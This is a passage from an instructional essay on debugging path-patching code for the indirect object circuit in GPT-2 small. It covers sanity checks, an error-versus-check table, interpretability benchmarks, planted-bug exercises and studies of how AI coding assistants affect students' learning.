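    diff = (out[Z[l]] - heads(orig[Z[l]])).abs().amax(dim=(0, 1, 3))
    print(l, diff.nonzero().flatten().tolist())         # [6] in layer 8, else []
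```

The output of head 8.6 should also equal its output in the ABC cache.

The second half of this check concerns positions. Frozen heads can't carry a change from one token to another, so a patch at S2 may alter the residual stream at S2 and nowhere else. `pass_c_hooks` patches the sender at every position, so the student needs a replacement cache that differs from the original only at S2:

```python
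_, rec = run(orig_tokens, record=[R])
keep, abc = abc, {n: v.clone() for n, v in orig.items()}
for n in Z:
    abc[n][rows, s2] = keep[n][rows, s2]
_, stream = pass_c_outputs((3, 0))
moved = (stream - rec[R]).abs().amax(-1) > 1e-3         # (batch, position)
print((moved.sum(1) == 1).all(), (orig_tokens[moved] == s_ids).all())
abc = keep
```

Both results should be True. The first checks that one position changed in each prompt. The second checks that the token at that position is the repeated name, so it will be False if the index is off by one because of a start token.

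### Agreement with simpler methods

No attention follows layer 11, so a head in that layer has no later heads to freeze. Path patching and ordinary activation patching both recompute the last MLP, so the head's path patching score to the logits must equal its activation patching score.

```python
def patch_one(sender):                    # activation patching, nothing frozen
    l, h = sender
    def patch(z, hook):
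        z = z.clone()
        heads(z)[:, :, h, :] = heads(abc[Z[l]])[:, :, h, :]
        return z
    return score(run(orig_tokens, [(Z[l], patch)])[0])

print(score_to_logits((11, 10)), patch_one((11, 10)))   # layer 11: equal
print(score_to_logits((8, 6)),   patch_one((8, 6)))     # should differ
```

The two scores for head 8.6 should be far apart, since the head affects the logits mostly through the Name Movers. If they agree, the freezing isn't working.

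The attribution check compares the code with direct logit attribution. When the heads, the MLPs and the final LayerNorm scale all keep their original values, a patch must change the logit difference by exactly the change in the sender's own attribution, as the derivation in the section on LayerNorm shows. The left side comes from a patched run and the right side from the caches alone:

```python
l, h = sender = (8, 6)
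new_r = end_stream(pass_c_hooks(sender) + freeze_mlps)
dz = (heads(abc[Z[l]]) - heads(orig[Z[l]]))[:, -1, h]         # (batch, 64)
delta = dz @ model.blocks[l].attn.W_O[h]                      # (batch, 768)
delta = delta - delta.mean(-1, keepdim=True)

print(((new_r - r) * u).sum(-1) / scale(r))             # attribution: equal,
print((delta * u).sum(-1) / scale(r))                   # prompt by prompt
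```

Both lines divide by `scale(r)`, so a mistake in that function would cancel. To test `scale(r)`, the student can compute `(r * u).sum(-1) / scale(r)`, add the difference between the two names' output biases, and compare the result with the logit difference of the unedited run.

### The caches and a positive control

Patching only reads from the caches, so they must be identical before and after the experiment:

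```python
before = {n: v.clone() for n, v in orig.items()}
# ... the whole experiment ...
print(all(torch.equal(before[n], orig[n]) for n in Z))  # cache: True
```

This check also needs the clone, because `before = dict(orig)` copies only the references, so the comparison would always succeed. Rerunning pass B at the end should also reproduce the original logits. If it doesn't, a hook is still attached to the model.

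A program that never changes anything passes every check that expects zero, so the set also needs at least one check that expects a nonzero effect. Patching from sender 8.6 to the Name Movers' queries should give a clearly negative score. That expectation comes from a published result, which a student working on an unfamiliar task won't have. The student can instead replace the sender's output with large random numbers to see whether a change can reach the model's output at all.

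The control should include the baseline mean logit difference between the original two names on both batches of prompts. It should be around 3.5 on the original prompts and close to zero on the ABC prompts. This is the only check here that catches a student swapping the two batches.

### Errors against checks

A tick means the check fails when the error is present, and a tick in brackets means it fails in some cases, such as when the student runs it after the main loop. The entries follow from the algorithm, not from a survey of student code. The layer 11 column covers only the comparison for a head in layer 11.

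| Error | Same prompt | Late sender | Freeze all | Pass C | Layer 11 | Attribution | Cache | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value copied from the wrong head or token | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Other heads left free, or only their attention patterns frozen | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Caches swapped in pass C | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Whole layer patched instead of one head | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
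| Sender's patch never takes effect | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Patch at the wrong token | | | | ✓ | | | | (✓) |
| Cached tensor overwritten | (✓) | (✓) | (✓) | ✓ | (✓) | ✓ | ✓ | |
| MLPs frozen by accident | | | | | ✓ | | | |
| Sender still patched in pass D | | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Hooks left attached | | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | (✓) |
| Receivers' heads frozen in pass D | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Original and ABC prompts exchanged | | | | | | | | ✓ |
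| Logits read at a padding token | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| LayerNorm scale missing or from the ABC prompt | | | | | | ✓ | | |

The same-prompt check is probably the first one a student thinks of, but it catches few errors. It passes even when the freezing is missing, when the prompts are exchanged, or when the sender stays patched in pass D. The replacement equals the original value, so it makes no difference where the code puts it or which routes it leaves open. The seven procedures tried on the small network gave effects from −8 to +3, but all seven give 0 when `h` is 2 on both prompts.

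Together, five of the checks (late sender, pass C, layer 11, attribution and control) cover every row. The other three are still worth running because their failures are easier to interpret. If the freeze-all check fails, the fault is in the freezing, whereas the attribution check can fail for half a dozen reasons.

The checks can have bugs too. A student can test them by breaking the program on purpose, for example by deleting the freezing hooks, and confirming that the expected checks fail. If the pass C check still succeeds without the hooks, it is comparing the wrong tensors.

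### A check that correct code fails

In edge patching, changing every edge that leaves a component is the same as activation patching the component. This equivalence can't be used to test four-pass path patching, because correct code won't reproduce the sender's activation patching score even if every later head is a receiver and the sender's direct effect on the logits is added.

Pass D holds each receiver at its recorded value, so a change in one receiver can't reach the next. In the small network, using both `p` and `r` as receivers gives −3, and the direct effect of `h` on the output adds −2. The sum is −5, but activation patching gives −8. Edge patching also gives −8 because it adds the sender's change to each receiver's current input, which includes changes from earlier receivers.

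The false check is harmful because the faulty program passes it. With `p` left unfrozen in pass C, the effect through the receivers becomes −6, and −6 plus −2 is −8. A student who trusts the check will remove the freezing, see the numbers match and conclude that the bug is gone.

Adding the final residual stream to the list of receivers doesn't help either. Pass D would then overwrite the whole stream at the end of the model, which discards the changes in all the other receivers and leaves only the direct −2.

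### A second implementation

Two programs written in different ways are unlikely to contain the same hook error, so agreement between them is good evidence that neither has one. AutoCircuit, the library presented in *How To Do Patching Fast*, is a useful comparison because it wraps the model's modules in new ones instead of using hooks. It stores the outputs of all components on the replacement prompt in one tensor, and during the patched run it fills a second tensor with the current outputs. At the receiver it adds the difference between the two tensors, multiplied by a mask that is 1 for the edges to patch and 0 for the rest.

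AutoCircuit doesn't implement Wang and colleagues' version, in which the MLPs recompute, so a student should compare AutoCircuit's scores with those from `pass_c_hooks(sender) + freeze_mlps`, which keeps the MLPs frozen. If the scores agree, only the change from frozen to recomputed MLPs remains untested, and the layer 11 check covers part of that.

The student can also write a second implementation by hand in a few lines. It takes the residual stream that enters layer 9 at END, adds the change in the sender's output, applies the layer's LayerNorm, multiplies by the query matrix of head 9.9 and adds the query bias. The result should equal the query recorded in pass C with the MLPs frozen.

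When two programs disagree, the error may be in the library. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* lists 47% test coverage for the library's activation patching module, which means that automated tests execute less than half of its lines. The untested lines may be correct, but the figure is a reason to investigate a disagreement instead of deferring to the library. Matching results can also be wrong, because two programs given the same wrong token positions or the same swapped prompts will produce the same wrong answer.

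### Models with a known circuit

Nobody knows the complete circuit of GPT-2 small, so you can't check a real head's score against a known answer. One alternative is to build a model whose algorithm you know in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program specifies what every component does.

Compiled models are convenient, but *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they use only a small part of the residual stream. This partly helps with finding bugs, because an unexpected non-zero score stands out. But some errors may not show up. For instance, if most heads write nothing, accidentally patching a whole layer gives the same score as patching one head.

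InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers meant to be more realistic. Eighty-five implement compiled programs, and one implements a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the known algorithm to particular components. During training, they patch a component by swapping its activation for its value on another input, make the same swap in the algorithm, and penalize the model if the two outputs differ.

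An earlier form of this training did not constrain components without an assigned role, so they could also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch these components and penalize any change in the output. For their 16 main models, they trained until the outputs matched on every validation example for both kinds of patch.

The indirect object model has six layers of four heads, with 64 numbers in the residual stream and 16 in each head. Its circuit has three steps: find the position of a duplicated token, pass on which name to suppress, and raise the logits of all the other names. Each step is assigned to a whole layer instead of a single head. A student can check that the layers with no assigned role score about zero and that the three steps connect in the right order. Porting the code to this model also exposes every place where it assumes 12 heads of 64 numbers. A faint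 unexpected connection between two layers isn't proof of a bug, because the training constrains only the components and not the connections between them.

### What a benchmark score says about code

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits on a common set of tasks, models and prompt pairs. Each method ranks the model's edges by importance. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure how closely each one reproduces the full model's logit difference. They summarize the gap across all sizes in one number, where 0 is best.

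They also trained a model with a known indirect object circuit, following the InterpBench approach. Because the circuit is known, they can measure how often a method ranks an edge from the true circuit above an edge from outside it. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing should average 0.5.

| Method | Gap on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Gap on Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
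|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate of edge patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

On the indirect object task, exact edge patching does best on GPT-2 small, but on the model with the known circuit it does worse than both a random ranking and the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

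A poor benchmark score isn't evidence that a suspicious heatmap comes from a bug, because the score also depends on the method, the number of examples and the rule for building a circuit. The benchmark's fixed prompt pairs are more useful for debugging. If two students run different programs on the same pairs, the random choice of names and places can't explain any difference in their results.

### Why matching the published heads is weak evidence

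A test is informative to the extent that faulty programs fail it. Suppose half of all first attempts at path patching are faulty, correct programs always recover the published heads, and 80% of faulty programs recover them too. Recovering those heads then raises the probability that a program is correct from 50% to only 56%. If only 5% of faulty programs recovered them, the probability would rise to 95%. These percentages are invented, but the high pass rate is realistic for this circuit, because ordinary activation patching finds the five strongest heads of stage 1, and code whose freezing step doesn't work can find all 15 heads from the four stages.

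The blank cells in the heatmaps are harder to match by accident than the dark ones, so it is better to compare both with the published results. Head 8.6 should have little direct effect on the logits, induction head 5.5 should have little direct effect on the Name Movers' queries, and no sender should matter much for the S-Inhibition heads' queries. A program that lets changes through by other routes will tend to get these cells wrong.

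### Setting the exercise

*The IOI circuit & activation patching*, from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), covers the task set-up, logit attribution, activation patching, path patching and a full replication of the circuit, in that order. This order suits the attribution and layer 11 checks because students write the two simpler methods those checks require before they reach path patching.

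The 12-week course from arena-in-12-weeks makes both path patching and the attribution exercises optional, so students who go on to path patching may lack one of the two comparisons. Students must submit a report with one activation patching heatmap, one attention-head result, the metric before and after patching, the direction of the patch, and one reason the result might not hold more widely. A teacher could use the same format for path patching and add the results of the checks.

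Students should write down their predictions before they run anything. In a one-hour class exercise on puns at Northeastern University, students spend the first 15 minutes writing a hypothesis about which layers and positions matter. They then rank the heads with a gradient method and validate the result by patching. There is no published pun circuit to copy, so students aren't tempted to stop debugging once the right heads appear. The validation step is weak because the exercise page calls it path patching, but students patch their top five heads together and measure the overall effect. The page's general recipe for path patching also doesn't mention freezing the heads in between.

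Before running path patching, a student should predict what a correct program would return and what one with a particular error would return. For example, they might write that the path from head 8.6 to the logits will score near zero if the code is correct, but strongly negative if the freezing fails. Writing this down takes a minute and makes a surprising number much harder to explain away.

### Planted bugs

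Teachers can also hand out code that contains a bug. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, tried this on a large scale in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Students wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini, which returned a program. If the program passed hidden tests, the system asked the same model to insert a small bug and showed the student the first version that compiled but failed the tests. One bug added 2 to a counter instead of 1. The teachers had warned the class that the generated code was likely to contain mistakes.

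The analysis covers 917 students and 2,636 sessions. It compares the inserted bugs with failures that arose naturally from the students' prompts:

| First buggy program in a session | Inserted bug | Natural failure |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code before prompting again | 68% | 45% |
| Editing fixed the program before the next prompt | 92% | 63% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

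Pădurean and colleagues don't treat the difference as a causal effect. The system inserted bugs only into programs that already worked, so the resulting buggy programs were bound to be closer to a solution. The data also come from the exercise and students' reflections afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone became better at debugging later.

The hidden tests showed the Auckland students that something was wrong and which test case had failed. In path patching, however, a missing `.clone()` in the patching loop produces a heatmap without raising an error. Students who receive faulty code without any tests may simply submit the heatmap.

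An instructor could adapt the idea by giving each group the four-pass code with one error from the table above, chosen so that the same-prompt check passes. The group has to find a check that fails, then use the pattern of passes and failures to narrow down the cause before editing the code. Swapped caches in pass C are a good first case because they make five checks fail. A sender that stays patched in pass D is harder to find because only the late-sender check fails.

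Marking should also prioritise the checks, so a circuit that misses a head but has working checks should earn more marks than a perfect diagram without any. A student can copy the diagram from the 2022 paper or produce it with faulty code, so it shows little about what they understood. A table of predicted and observed values for each check is more informative, especially if it includes a result from deliberately broken code to show that each check can fail.

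### AI coding assistants

An AI assistant can write the whole exercise, so it is unclear what the student learns from it. The best evidence so far comes from a randomized experiment that Shen and Tamkin ran at Anthropic (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could ask a GPT-4o chat assistant that could produce complete solutions, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

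The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference Shen and Tamkin report as 17% (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). That group wasn't significantly faster (p = 0.39). The gap was largest on the debugging questions, although that breakdown was not preregistered.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The four participants who repeatedly asked it to find or check their errors averaged 24%, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may reflect who they were. The study also lasted only about an hour and tested working programmers, not students. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents that write code on their own, which are now common, but they didn't test one.

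Their explanation for the gap is that participants without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and many of those errors forced people to understand how Trio works. Path patching doesn't provide this practice by default, because its typical bugs raise no exception. A failed sanity check can take the place of the error message, showing the student that something is wrong and giving them a reason to think about which pass is responsible.

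Other recent studies are smaller and provide less evidence about learning. In *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance* (2026), only 8 of 20 students used the debugging assistant in a 90-minute session, though most liked the idea. In *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, Kurniawan, Noller and colleagues (2025) built a tool meant to keep students involved in finding the bug, because they think many AI repair tools encourage over-reliance. Their students found it effective for fixing logic errors, which is different from being able to fix them alone. None of these studies involved interpretability code.

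A class could collect some evidence of its own. *Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (2026) describes a course in which two groups wrote code for 30 minutes, one with an AI assistant and one without, then swapped conditions for a second task. The teachers and students analysed the results together. Everybody could use AI in the course's debugging session, so that session offers no comparison, but the swap would work well with two planted bugs of similar difficulty.

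A ban on AI assistants is hard to enforce in homework. In the first two pilots for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% and then about 25% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. It is more practical to allow an assistant for the four-pass code and have students write their predictions in class. The teacher can then change one line of each student's program and ask that student which checks will fail.
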